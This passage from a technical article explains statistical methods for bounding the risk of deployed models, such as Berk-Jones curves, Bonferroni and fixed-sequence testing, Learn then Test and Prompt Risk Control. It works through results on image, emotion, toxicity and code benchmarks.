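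The obvious way to do this takes on the order of n³ operations. *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (Moscovich, 2020) reduces this to order n² by passing several limits in one jump and then subtracting the probability of the paths that broke a limit on the way. With 10,000 examples, one such calculation takes 0.15 seconds.

Simulation would be a simpler way to find s, but it works poorly when δ is very small. After a Bonferroni correction for 500 thresholds, δ = 0.05 becomes 0.0001. Only one simulated sample in 10,000 would then break a limit, so an accurate estimate would take millions of samples.

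The result depends only on n and δ, so one search is enough for all candidates with the same sample size and share of δ. Weine and colleagues' software includes tables for samples of up to a million observations at the 5% error level and up to 500,000 at the 1% level. These tables are for the two-sided band, so a deployer who needs a CDF lower bound still has to run the one-sided calculation.

### Dropping the order statistics that do not matter

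The CVaR at level 0.9 depends only on quantiles at level 0.9 and above. With 500 losses, about 469 of the 500 Berk-Jones limits lie below 0.9 and don't affect it, yet the critical value must account for all of them. Snell and colleagues therefore introduced truncated Berk-Jones statistics, which they present as one of their paper's main contributions.

The one-sided version takes the minimum only over the order statistics from k to n. A minimum over fewer terms is less likely to be very small, so the critical value rises, and so do the remaining limits. The procedure chooses the smallest k for which b(k) reaches 0.9, which takes a further search because each k has its own critical value. With 500 losses and δ = 0.05, k must lie between 462, the smallest value that would work if only one order statistic were bounded, and about 470, where the full Berk-Jones curve reaches 0.9.

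The two-sided version is for a VaR interval. If the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95, this version also drops the order statistics above the first one whose limit reaches 0.95.

Truncation limits how freely the deployer can change the risk measure afterwards. The one-sided curve is 0 until X(k) and then jumps to b(k), so its bound on the median is X(k), the same as its bound on the 0.9-quantile. That bound is valid but gives the deployer almost no information about a typical response. The two-sided curve stays level from its last limit until the maximum loss, so it also gives a poor bound on the CVaR. The deployer has to choose the range before looking at the losses. At the extremes, a range containing a single order statistic gives Wilks's rule, and the range from 0 to 1 gives the full Berk-Jones curve.

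### The comparison on MS-COCO

Snell and colleagues compared all these bounds on the MS-COCO photographs, using an image classifier that scores each picture for 80 kinds of object. A threshold turns the scores into a list of objects. The loss is 1 minus the average of the share of objects present that the list includes and the share of absent objects that it leaves out.

Each of 1,000 trials randomly split 2,000 images into 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. Each method computed a bound for each of 500 thresholds, with δ = 0.05 divided among them, and selected the threshold with the lowest bound. The table gives the average guarantee followed by the actual value on the test images. The VaR and CVaR are at level 0.9, and the interval is from 0.85 to 0.95.

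| Method | Mean | VaR | VaR interval | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.097 / 0.048 | 0.968 / 0.154 | – | – |
| Waudby-Smith-Ramdas | 0.055 / 0.048 | – | – | – |
| DKW, level by level | – | 0.287 / 0.150 | 0.744 / 0.146 | 1.0 / 0.500 |
| Order statistics, level by level | – | 0.166 / 0.132 | 0.189 / 0.138 | 0.454 / 0.208 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.142 / 0.048 | 0.287 / 0.150 | 0.581 / 0.144 | 0.971 / 0.228 |
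| Berk-Jones | 0.088 / 0.048 | 0.179 / 0.134 | 0.189 / 0.138 | 0.453 / 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones, one-sided | – | – | 0.183 / 0.137 | 0.419 / 0.207 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones, two-sided | – | – | 0.182 / 0.137 | – |

The CVaR guarantee improves the most, falling from 0.971 to 0.453 when Berk-Jones replaces Kolmogorov-Smirnov. The Berk-Jones curve assigns a loss of 1 to at most about 30% of the worst tenth, compared with 96% for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Truncation lowers the guarantee further, to 0.419, a drop more than twice the variation between trials, which was about 0.015. The guarantee is still about double the actual CVaR of 0.207.

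Simpler methods give tighter bounds when the deployer needs to bound only one quantity. For a single VaR, the upper bound was 0.166 using one order statistic and 0.179 using Berk-Jones. For the mean, Berk-Jones was slightly tighter than Hoeffding-Bentkus, but the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound was much tighter than both.

Converting a bound on the mean into a bound on a quantile gives a loose result. By Markov's inequality, the 0.9-quantile of a nonnegative loss is at most ten times its mean, so a bound of 0.097 on the mean gives a bound of 0.97 on the quantile, close to the 0.968 in the table.

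The methods that work level by level cover a range by bounding a grid of quantiles, 10 for the VaR interval and 50 for the CVaR, and dividing δ among them. With DKW and 50 levels, the amount subtracted from the sample shares grows to about 0.115, so the curve never reaches 0.9 before the maximum loss and the CVaR bound is 1 for every threshold. This comparison understates DKW's performance, because the inequality already holds at every loss at once and doesn't require dividing δ. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov row shows the result without the division.

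The failed DKW bound also led to a bad choice of thresholds. All 500 thresholds had a bound of 1, so the method had no basis for choosing among them. The selected thresholds had an actual CVaR of 0.500, which is the loss from listing either all 80 objects or none for every picture. The other methods selected thresholds similar to one another, with CVaRs between 0.207 and 0.228. Apart from the DKW case, a tighter bound lowered the loss the deployer could guarantee but had much less effect on which threshold they deployed.

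All 1,000 trials re-split the same 2,000 images, so they show how the bounds vary with the sample but not how the bounds would perform on other tasks. Snell and colleagues also compared the bounds at a fixed threshold on MS-COCO, the image dataset CIFAR-100 and Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The truncated bounds were the lowest in each case. None of these systems generates text, so the improvement could be quite different in size for a chatbot's toxicity scores.

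### How often the bounds failed

The next table gives the full failure counts from Snell and colleagues' 1,000 splits of CIFAR-100 and the Reddit comments, with a fixed threshold and δ = 0.05. The risk bound is for the VaR interval from 0.6 to 0.9, and the curve fails if it rises above the held-out CDF at any point.

| Method | CIFAR-100: risk bound failed | CIFAR-100: curve failed | Reddit: risk bound failed | Reddit: curve failed |
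|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW, level by level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Order statistics, level by level | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| Berk-Jones | 0 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones, one-sided | 0 | 26 | 3 | 41 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones, two-sided | 2 | 41 | 5 | 43 |

The held-out losses are a sample, so these counts only approximate the true failure rates. The two-sided truncated curve failed in 41 and 43 trials, close to the permitted 50, so it has little room for improvement on these data. Its bound on the VaR interval has more slack, failing in only 2 and 5 trials. The interval averages the quantiles between 0.6 and 0.9, and a curve that is slightly too high at one level is usually low enough at the others to compensate.

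The methods that divide δ among grid levels failed far less often, because they add up the failure probabilities of all 50 levels as if failures at neighbouring levels never coincided.

Failures became rarer still when the methods also had to choose among 500 thresholds. In the MS-COCO trials for the VaR interval and the CVaR, the curve for the selected threshold failed at most 7 times in 1,000, and the risk bound at most once. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the Bonferroni correction, which they describe as assuming that the thresholds are independent, although it is valid under any dependence. It is overcautious here because neighbouring thresholds produce almost the same lists of objects, so their bounds tend to fail on the same samples. The correction adds up their failure probabilities as if they never failed together.

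## Choosing a threshold or setting among many candidates

A bound with a 5% failure probability holds for a threshold the deployer fixed before looking at the validation losses. In practice, deployers try many thresholds and keep the one that looks best, and its validation losses are often low partly by luck.

### Why the best-looking candidate needs a wider margin

Suppose 25 thresholds all have risks slightly above the limit, and the deployer checks each with a test that approves a bad threshold 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, calculate that even with a 1% error rate, 50 independent tests have a 39.5% chance of at least one false approval. Tests that share a validation set tend to make the same errors,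 so the true chance is usually lower, but the deployer doesn't know by how much.

Farzaneh and Simeone also demonstrate the problem on real data, using a simple classifier with one adjustable setting. The risk limit was 0.2 and δ was 0.1, so the risk could exceed the limit in at most 10% of cases. Over repeated splits of the data, the setting with the lowest validation loss exceeded the limit more often than that, while a selection rule that accounted for the search did not.

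The Bonferroni correction repairs the guarantee by dividing δ by the number of candidates, m. The deployer computes a CDF lower bound for each candidate with failure probability δ/m. The chance that at least one curve fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one curve fails) ≤ m × δ/m = δ

By Theorem 7 in Snell and colleagues, with probability at least 1−δ, all m curves and all the risk bounds computed from them are valid simultaneously.

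Choosing among many candidates requires a wider margin for each one. The next table shows which of 500 sorted losses serves as the upper bound on the 0.9-quantile when the overall δ is 0.05.

| Candidates | δ for each | DKW subtraction | DKW bound | Single order statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 478th | 462nd |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.079 | 490th | 469th |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 498th | 474th |

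Correcting for 500 candidates moves the DKW bound up 20 places in the sorted sample, to the third-largest loss. The exact binomial bound moves up only 12 places, leaving 26 losses above it. The corrected DKW bound is vacuous for quantile levels above 0.904, but a single order statistic can still bound quantiles up to a level of about 0.98.

The correction for multiple candidates also lowers the sample mean needed to pass. With Hoeffding's formula, 500 examples and a risk limit of 0.1, the highest sample mean that passes is 0.045 for one fixed candidate, 0.021 for 25 candidates and 0.004 for 500.

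More data can offset this. To keep the same margin under the Hoeffding and DKW formulas, the sample has to grow in proportion to ln(m/δ). With δ = 0.05, 20 candidates need twice as many examples as one candidate, 400 need three times as many, and 8,000 need four times as many. Each added candidate requires fewer extra examples than the one before, so making an already large grid of thresholds finer takes fairly little extra data.

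### Two ways to select

Once all the bounds hold simultaneously, the deployer can select a candidate in two ways. The first, used by Snell and colleagues, is to choose the candidate with the lowest upper bound on the risk measure. This needs no risk limit, and the deployer reports that bound as the guarantee. It works well if the loss already reflects everything that matters. Their loss for image labelling, for example, penalises both missed objects and false labels.

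Choosing the candidate with the lowest bound can work poorly when the loss measures only one side of a trade-off. For example, a toxicity filter that blocks every response would be chosen because it produces no toxic output. The deployer can instead form a certified set of all candidates whose bound is at most α, then choose among them by another criterion, such as the share of harmless responses that the filter lets through. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al.) uses this approach.

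Neither rule needs fresh data for the final choice. With probability at least 1−δ, every candidate's bound holds, so the chosen candidate's bound holds however the deployer chose it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the deployer may even estimate the second criterion on the same validation set.

However, that second estimate has no guarantee of its own. If ten filters pass and the deployer keeps the one that let through the largest share of harmless responses in the sample, its true share is probably somewhat lower. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) defines a similar bias for classifiers, the adaptive overfitting gap, as the difference in test accuracy between a setting chosen on the test set and one chosen on separate validation data. To report the second criterion reliably, the deployer needs either new examples or a corrected bound on that criterion as well.

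Simultaneous bounds also let the deployer set α after seeing the results, because the bounds don't depend on α. If the lowest bound is 0.12, the deployer can decide whether that is acceptable and report it as the guarantee. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) uses this property in a method where the user compares the risks at different thresholds, picks one, and takes the bound at that threshold as α. The method covers a continuous range of thresholds, but its bounds require the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises.

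### Selecting by the measure that will be reported

Snell and colleagues tested how much the choice of risk measure matters for selection. In one task, a language model trained for classification labeled Reddit comments with up to 28 emotions, and a threshold on its scores determined which emotions it reported. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 comments to compute Berk-Jones bounds for 500 thresholds, selected the threshold with the lowest bound on one measure, and recorded its bounds on all four measures. The table gives the average bounds.

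| Measure used to select | Mean | VaR | VaR interval | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.147 | 0.503 | 0.472 | 0.700 |
| VaR | 0.178 | 0.230 | 0.312 | 0.627 |
| VaR interval | 0.195 | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.589 |
| CVaR | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.570 |

In each column, the lowest guarantee necessarily comes from selecting by that column's measure, because the rule picks the threshold with the lowest bound on that measure in every trial. A deployer who selected by the mean and then reported the VaR could guarantee only that it was at most 0.503, more than twice the 0.230 available from another threshold. Selecting by the VaR instead would have raised the guaranteed mean only from 0.147 to 0.178.

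The differences were smaller on the MS-COCO photographs, where selecting by the mean gave a VaR guarantee of 0.203 instead of 0.179. On CIFAR-100, selecting by CVaR lowered the CVaR guarantee only slightly, from 0.664 to 0.627, but more than doubled the guaranteed mean, from 0.156 to 0.353. A deployer who expects to report several measures would benefit from looking at all the guarantees before choosing. This does not affect the error rate, because all the curves are valid simultaneously.

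### Testing candidates against a fixed limit

A deployer who already knows the risk limit α can often avoid the full Bonferroni correction. *Learn then Test* tests the null hypothesis, for each candidate, that its risk exceeds α. The deployer computes a p-value for each candidate. For any u between 0 and 1, a candidate whose risk exceeds α has a probability of at most u of getting a p-value of u or less.

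For the mean, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value when the sample mean X̄ is below α:

p = exp( −2n(α − X̄)² )

With 500 losses, α = 0.1 and a sample mean of 0.045, the p-value is 0.049. The p-value is at most 0.05 exactly when the upper bound at δ = 0.05 is at most 0.1. With a Bonferroni correction, the deployer approves every candidate whose p-value is at most δ/m, which gives the same certified set as before.

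*Quantile Learn-Then-Test* (Farzaneh, Park and Simeone, 2024) extends the procedure to quantiles. Only the p-value changes, and inverting a confidence bound on the quantile gives a suitable one. For example, to test whether the 0.9-quantile is at most α, one can count the losses at or below α and compute the probability of a count at least that high if each loss had only a 90% chance of being at or below α. If 474 of 500 losses are at or below α, the p-value is about 0.00007.

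#### When the loss falls steadily

The method of Bates and colleagues needs no correction for considering many settings if the loss never rises as the setting increases. Prediction sets are the standard example. If the loss counts only missing labels, adding labels to a set can remove an error but never cause one.

The deployer computes an ordinary upper bound on the risk of each setting, at the full δ. Starting from the safest setting, they move towards riskier ones for as long as the bound stays below α. Suppose the true risk equals α at some boundary setting. The deployer can choose a setting that is too risky only by moving past the boundary, which requires the bound there to be below the true risk. The probability of that single event is at most δ, however many settings there are.

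The loss in Snell and colleagues' image task doesn't qualify, because lowering the threshold adds both correct and false objects.

#### When the deployer can fix an order

Fixed sequence testing extends the same idea to losses that can rise and fall. Before looking at the validation data, the deployer orders the candidates, starting with the one most likely to pass. They then test each at the full δ and stop at the first failure. The certified set contains every candidate that passed.

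The procedure makes an error only if it approves the first bad candidate in the order, because it reaches later candidates only after approving that one. The probability of this is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the order is wrong, but if the order is badly wrong, the first candidate may fail, leaving the deployer with no approved candidate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version with several starting points, for when the deployer does not know where the good candidates are. With 20 starting points, each sequence uses δ/20, a much smaller correction than dividing δ among 1,000 thresholds. A more general version, sequential graphical testing, gives each candidate a share of δ. When a candidate passes, its share goes to other candidates according to weights the deployer set in advance.

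These methods use more of the permitted error than Bonferroni does. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs with δ = 0.1, graphical testing selected settings that broke the limits in 10% of trials. The guarantee allows this, but a deployer should therefore treat δ as a real error rate here.

Without a correction for multiple candidates, the guarantee holds only for a risk limit α chosen in advance. Changing α can change which candidate is the first bad one, and each such candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. If the deployer tries ten limits and reports the most attractive result, the overall chance of error can be well above δ. Bates and colleagues' rule has the same problem, since its boundary also moves with α. Bonferroni-corrected bounds avoid it because they cover every candidate at once.

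Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested another kind of simultaneous bound, derived from a uniform concentration inequality, but it performed poorly. They say this is because it solves a harder problem than the deployer needs to solve.

### When a language model should abstain

A language model that gives a confidence score with each answer can abstain when the score falls below a threshold, which the deployer has to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this problem for image classifiers, and the same calculation applies to a language model if someone can mark its answers as right or wrong.

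Suppose the deployer wants at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong, with δ = 0.05. They run the model on 500 representative questions, mark the answers, and test five thresholds from strict to lenient. At each threshold, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few wrong answers if the true error rate were 10%:

p = P( Binomial(answers given, 0.1) ≤ wrong answers )

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

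| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 0.0016 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 0.0035 |
| 0.7 | 280 | 17 | 6.1% | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 410 | 36 | 8.8% | 0.23 |

Testing in order, the deployer approves the first four thresholds and stops at 0.5. Of those approved, they would choose 0.6, because it lets the model answer the most questions, 70%. Under Bonferroni, each p-value would have to be at most 0.01, so only 0.9 and 0.8 would pass, and the model would answer 40% of the questions. Without a statistical test, the deployer might have chosen 0.5, since its error rate in the sample is below 10%. But a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would have a sample error rate at least that low in about 23% of samples.

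The starting threshold needs to be low enough that the model answers a reasonable number of questions. At a threshold of 0.99, the model might answer only 15. Even if every answer were right, the p-value would be 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21, and the procedure would stop at once with nothing approved. A perfect record needs at least 29 answers to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 predictions in their ImageNet experiment, which used 5,000 calibration images.

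The error rate among answered questions can rise or fall as the threshold increases, because both the number of errors and the number of answers change, so Bates and colleagues' simpler rule does not apply. It would apply if the deployer divided the errors by all 500 questions, since raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but not add them. The threshold of 0.5 would then pass, with 36 errors in 500 and a p-value of about 0.02. However, the guarantee would be weaker, because it would limit the share of questions that receive wrong answers, not the share of answers that are wrong. A model that nearly always abstained could meet it even if the few answers it gave were very unreliable.

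#### When to stop sampling

A system can sample more answers instead of abstaining, stopping when its confidence that at least one is acceptable reaches a threshold. *Reliable Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh, 2025) lists work by Quach and colleagues from 2023 as an application of Learn then Test to such thresholds. A natural loss is 1 if none of the sampled answers is acceptable and 0 otherwise.

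If the threshold only controls when to stop, sampling for longer can never raise this loss, so the deployer can use the rule for monotone losses. The threshold that samples the most would have the lowest guaranteed loss, so the deployer should set a limit on the loss and choose the approved threshold that uses the fewest samples. If a second threshold removes poor answers from the set, making it stricter may remove the only acceptable answer and raise the loss. The loss is then no longer monotone, so the deployer has to test pairs of thresholds.

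### Limiting several losses at once

A deployer may want to limit several losses at once, such as toxicity and unhelpfulness. A candidate is acceptable only if it meets every limit, so the null hypothesis is that it breaks at least one. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a separate p-value for each loss and use the largest as the candidate's overall p-value.

Using a candidate's largest p-value as its overall p-value requires no further division of δ. If a candidate breaks the toxicity limit, its toxicity p-value is unlikely to be small, and the largest p-value can't be smaller than that one. For example, a fixed prompt with p-values of 0.01 for toxicity and 0.03 for unhelpfulness has an overall p-value of 0.03 and passes at δ = 0.05. However, a good candidate has to pass every test on the same sample, so adding losses makes it more likely to fail.

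The saving again depends on fixing the limits in advance. If the deployer instead reports upper bounds on both losses and decides later what is acceptable, both bounds must hold at once, so δ must limit the probability that either one fails.

Usually only some of the limits matter at a given setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues used three thresholds to control an object detector, with separate losses for missing objects, imprecise outlines and wrong labels. They chose the approved setting that came closest to the limit for wrong labels, and the other two losses were well below their limits.

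### Pareto testing and early exit

With several thresholds, the number of combinations grows quickly and there is no obvious order in which to test them. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the validation set to find an order:

1. On the first part, estimate every loss and cost for each combination. Discard any combination that another beats on all of them. The rest form the Pareto frontier.
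2. Compute p-values on the first part and sort the remaining combinations from lowest to highest.
3. On the second part, test the combinations in this order at the full δ and stop at the first failure.
4. Choose the cheapest combination that passed.

The order depends only on the first part, so it is fixed with respect to the second, and the argument for fixed sequence testing applies.

Splitting the data can give a smaller margin than applying Bonferroni to the full sample. If each half has n/2 examples, Hoeffding's margin on the second half is √(ln(1/δ)/n). Bonferroni's margin on the full sample, with m candidates, is √(ln(m/δ)/(2n)). The two are equal when m = 1/δ, so at δ = 0.05 an even split gives the smaller margin when there are more than 20 candidates. The smaller margin helps only if the first half has put a good candidate at the front of the order.

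Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied the method to early exit, which saves computation by letting a model stop before its last layer. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, for five text classification tasks. A small classifier attached to each of the 12 layers made a prediction, and the model stopped once the prediction's confidence reached a threshold. Two other thresholds determined how many words to drop from the input and how many attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other, to switch off. Together, the three thresholds gave 6,480 combinations of settings.

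The loss was 1 when the full model was right and the shortened one wrong, and 0 otherwise. The aim was to keep the average loss below a limit using as little computation as possible, with δ = 0.1. For 500 examples, Hoeffding's margin after a Bonferroni correction would be 0.105, so even a combination with zero average loss would fail at a risk limit of 0.1. If the examples were split evenly, the margin would be 0.068.

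Pareto testing used the least computation of all the valid methods, for every limit and on every task. One alternative ordered the combinations by p-value alone, without first removing those that used more computation for no reduction in risk. The settings it chose were slightly further below the risk limit but used more computation. Two other methods did not correct for testing multiple candidates. One required only that the sample loss be below the limit, and the other required each p-value to be below δ. On a task that pairs questions with possible answers, both exceeded the risk limit in more than the permitted 10% of 100 splits.

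Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also simultaneously limited the average loss of accuracy and the loss for the worst-affected class. A strict limit on the average determined the choice, but when that limit was looser, the limit for the worst-affected class did. The experiments cover classification with a small model, so the savings could be quite different for a large model that writes long answers.

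All the combinations that pass are valid together, so the deployer can also switch between them at random from one query to the next and keep the mean loss within its limit, because the mean of a mixture is the average of the separate means. CVaR, however, can exceed its limit under this kind of switching. Suppose one setting always has a loss of 0.5, and another has a loss of 1 on 5% of queries and 0 on the rest. Each has a CVaR of 0.5 at level 0.9, but if the deployer uses each for half of the queries, the CVaR is 0.625.

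### Stopping the test early

The methods above score every candidate on a fixed number of examples. With 25 candidates and 500 queries, this takes 12,500 model outputs, many of them from candidates that were clearly bad after the first 50 queries. King's College London (2025) describes this as a limitation of standard Learn then Test, which requires the deployer to fix all evaluation decisions and the test length in advance. Someone who checks the p-values after every batch and stops when they look good has extra chances to make an error.

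Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, remove this restriction by using e-processes in place of p-values. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that works like the money of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the candidate's mean loss is below α. After each loss X, they multiply their money by

1 + b(α − X)

where b is the size of the bet. If the true mean is α or more, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The chance that their money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, no matter when they stop.

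With α = 0.1 and b = 1, each loss of 0 multiplies the money by 1.1, and each loss of 1 multiplies it by 0.1. A single fixed candidate passes at δ = 0.05 when the money reaches 20, which takes 32 losses of 0 in a row. An exact binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 29, so being able to stop at any time requires only three more in this case. With 25 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the money has to reach 500, which takes 66 losses of 0 in a row. After a single loss of 1, a candidate needs about 25 losses of 0 to regain the money it lost.

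Because the evidence stays valid at every point, the deployer can drop weak candidates early and use the remaining queries on promising ones. The adaptive method mostly evaluates the candidates with the strongest evidence so far, and occasionally picks one at random. Zecchin and colleagues report that it matched the performance of standard Learn then Test with a fraction of the testing rounds, in tests that included choosing prompts.

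The method can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad candidates in the approved set. This is easier to satisfy and usually approves more candidates, but it is a weaker guarantee for someone who will deploy only one. Even if 5% of the approved candidates are bad on average, the one with the lowest cost or the best score on some other criterion may be bad much more often than 5% of the time. A deployer who wants to choose freely from the approved set needs the stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the set contains no bad candidates.

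## Selecting a prompt under a risk limit

Prompt Risk Control applies the bounds and the correction for multiple candidates to a list of prompts. Prompts have no natural order from safe to risky, and the only way to find out how the model behaves with a given prompt is to run the model on it. Zollo and colleagues therefore test every prompt on the list and let the deployer choose only among those that pass.

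### From a list of prompts to an approved set

The deployer starts with m prompts, n representative queries, a loss, a risk measure, a risk limit α and a failure probability δ. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the list of prompts before looking at any validation losses.
2. Send every query to the model once with each prompt and store the m × n responses.
3. Score each response. This gives a table of losses with one row per query and one column per prompt.
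4. From each column, compute an upper bound on that prompt's risk with failure probability δ/m.
5. Put every prompt whose bound is at most α into the approved set.
6. From the approved set, choose the prompt that does best on a second measure, such as helpfulness.

Zollo and colleagues call the approved set a risk-controlling prompt set. If R(p) is the true risk of prompt p in deployment, a set P̂ has this property when

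P( R(p) ≤ α for every p in P̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ

As with thresholds, the deployer may compare the approved prompts' helpfulness on the same queries, or simply take the prompt with the lowest bound.

One response per prompt and query is enough even if the model's answers are random. The loss distribution then reflects the random draws of both the query and the response. However, the live system must produce its responses in the same way as the validation run. If the live system generates three responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one, the validation run must do this too.

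The deployer has to fix the list of candidate prompts in advance because a prompt written in response to results on the validation queries will tend to do better on those queries than on new ones. Suppose the deployer reads the toxic responses, adds a sentence to the prompt to prevent them, and tests it again on the same queries. The guarantee does not hold for the new prompt, even if the deployer counts it as one more candidate, because the Bonferroni correction covers only prompts chosen without seeing the losses.

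PAC-Bayes bounds, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) contrasts with Prompt Risk Control, allow a freer search. Instead of a short list, the deployer fixes a probability for every possible prompt, for example the probability that some language model would write that text. An optimizer can then search among all prompts, and the bound becomes looser the less probable the prompt it finds. In the simplest version of this idea, Hoeffding's margin for a prompt with prior probability q is

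√( (ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If 20 prompts each have a probability of 1/20, this is the ordinary Bonferroni correction. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.077 for each of these prompts and 0.22 for a prompt with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* points out that an optimizer may well return unusual text with a low probability, which makes such bounds hard to use when data are scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds also typically concern the average loss, so they can't replace a bound on the tail.

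### Why access to the outputs is enough

None of the six steps uses the model's weights, training data or internal probabilities. The bounds are calculated from losses, which the deployer can compute from the text of the responses. The procedure therefore works for a commercial model available only through a paid API.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to work with prompts. Many hosted models don't return a confidence score that the deployer could put a threshold on, so the prompt is the main thing the deployer can still adjust. For example, Anthropic's interface for its Claude models has no option to return the probabilities of words, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

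Generating the responses takes most of the compute. Calculating the bounds takes little time on an ordinary computer, so the guarantee requires almost no extra compute if the deployer already planned to run and score every prompt.

### The chatbot experiment

Zollo and colleagues tried the procedure with δ = 0.05, requiring at least 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity of at most 0.05. They generated the responses with Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google with 11.3 billion parameters. The queries came from a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless chatbots.

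Zollo and colleagues ran 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's query) on 3,500 queries, producing 70,000 responses. Two automatic scorers rated the responses instead of human judges. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each response for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and obscenity, and the highest score was the loss. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored helpfulness. The researchers bounded the VaR at level 0.925 with a Berk-Jones curve.

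The prompt with the highest average reward had a VaR at level 0.925 above the limit of 0.05 on held-out queries. The prompt with the highest reward among those that Prompt Risk Control approved stayed below the limit.

The two prompts are almost the same. Both begin by describing the model as a helpful chatbot. This is followed by a request for accurate information, wisdom and friendliness in the prompt with the best reward, and for positivity, knowledge and kindness in the approved one. It would be hard to predict from the wording which prompt has the more toxic tail.

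Zollo and colleagues print the response at the 0.925-quantile of toxicity for each prompt. Under the best-reward prompt, a user asked how to cause a deadly accident, and the model suggested a method. Under the approved prompt, the response at the same quantile was a harmless answer to a factual question, and the model refused to help with the accident question. These examples illustrate the difference but are weak evidence, because the guarantee allows up to 7.5% of the approved prompt's responses to exceed the toxicity limit, and those could include answers to other dangerous questions.

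A more serious weakness is that Detoxify scores the response without the query. In another example from their appendix, a user asked how to poison a water supply, and the model politely offered to help. Such a calm reply may well get a low toxicity score. The guarantee applies to Detoxify's scores, so it limits abusive language much better than it limits help with harmful plans. The reward model scores the response together with the query, but Zollo and colleagues used it only to rank the prompts that had passed.

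The experiment also shows the procedure working on only one validation sample, so it doesn't measure how often the procedure fails. The candidate prompts were probably less varied than a real deployer's would be. The roughly 50 system prompts in the appendix all open with the same sentence, and none includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

#### What 3,500 queries can establish

With 20 prompts, each bound has a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The next table shows which of the 3,500 sorted toxicity scores serves as the upper bound on the 0.925-quantile. A prompt passes if that score is at most 0.05.

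| Bound | Score used | Quantile of the sample | Responses that may exceed 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single order statistic | 3,281st | 93.7% | 219 |
| Berk-Jones | about 3,300th | 94.3% | about 200 |
| DKW | 3,340th | 95.4% | 160 |

The DKW rank comes from subtracting √(ln(400)/7,000) = 0.029. The Berk-Jones rank is a rough estimate from a large-sample formula, because finding the exact value requires searching for a critical value. A prompt that only just met the requirement would produce about 262 responses above 0.05.

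The choice of bound can decide whether a good prompt passes. If 5% of a prompt's responses truly exceed the limit, which is well within the requirement, the prompt would pass the DKW rule in about 13% of samples and either of the other two rules in nearly all samples. Zollo and colleagues needed to bound only one VaR, so they could have used a single order statistic, which would have allowed about 20 more responses over the limit than their Berk-Jones curve.

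With this many queries, testing 20 prompts instead of one only slightly reduces the number of responses allowed above 0.05. The single order statistic would allow 236 for one fixed prompt, compared with 219 for each of 20. The reduction is proportionally larger in smaller samples. With 500 queries, the allowance falls from 27 to 21. The DKW rule could not approve any of the 20 prompts with 500 queries, even if no response exceeded the limit, because it needs at least 533 queries. The single order statistic needs at least 77.

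### The code experiment

In the test of CodeLlama-7b described earlier, the list contained only one prompt, so Zollo and colleagues used the full δ of 0.05. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. Ten exercises served as worked examples in one version of the prompt, which left 964. Each of the 100 trials used 500 of these to compute the bound and the other 464 to check it.

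Zollo and colleagues plot the Hoeffding and Hoeffding-Bentkus bounds without printing the values, but a calculation gives an idea of the difference. If the model failed on 150 of the 500 tasks, so that the mean loss in the sample was 0.30, the upper bounds at δ = 0.05 would be about:

| Method | Upper bound on the mean loss |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.355 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.345 |
| Exact binomial | 0.336 |

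Zollo and colleagues did not include the exact binomial bound in their comparison.

The loss is 0 if any of ten attempts passes the tests, so a bound of 0.35 means only that the model can solve at least 65% of such tasks if someone can pick out a correct program. If a product shows the user a single program, the deployer would have to score single attempts instead.

The appendix lists 12 system prompts, which Zollo and colleagues tried with zero to three worked examples. Someone who ran all 48 combinations and picked the best would need a Hoeffding margin of 0.083 instead of 0.055, and a larger one if they also varied the order of the examples.

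### Use on newer models

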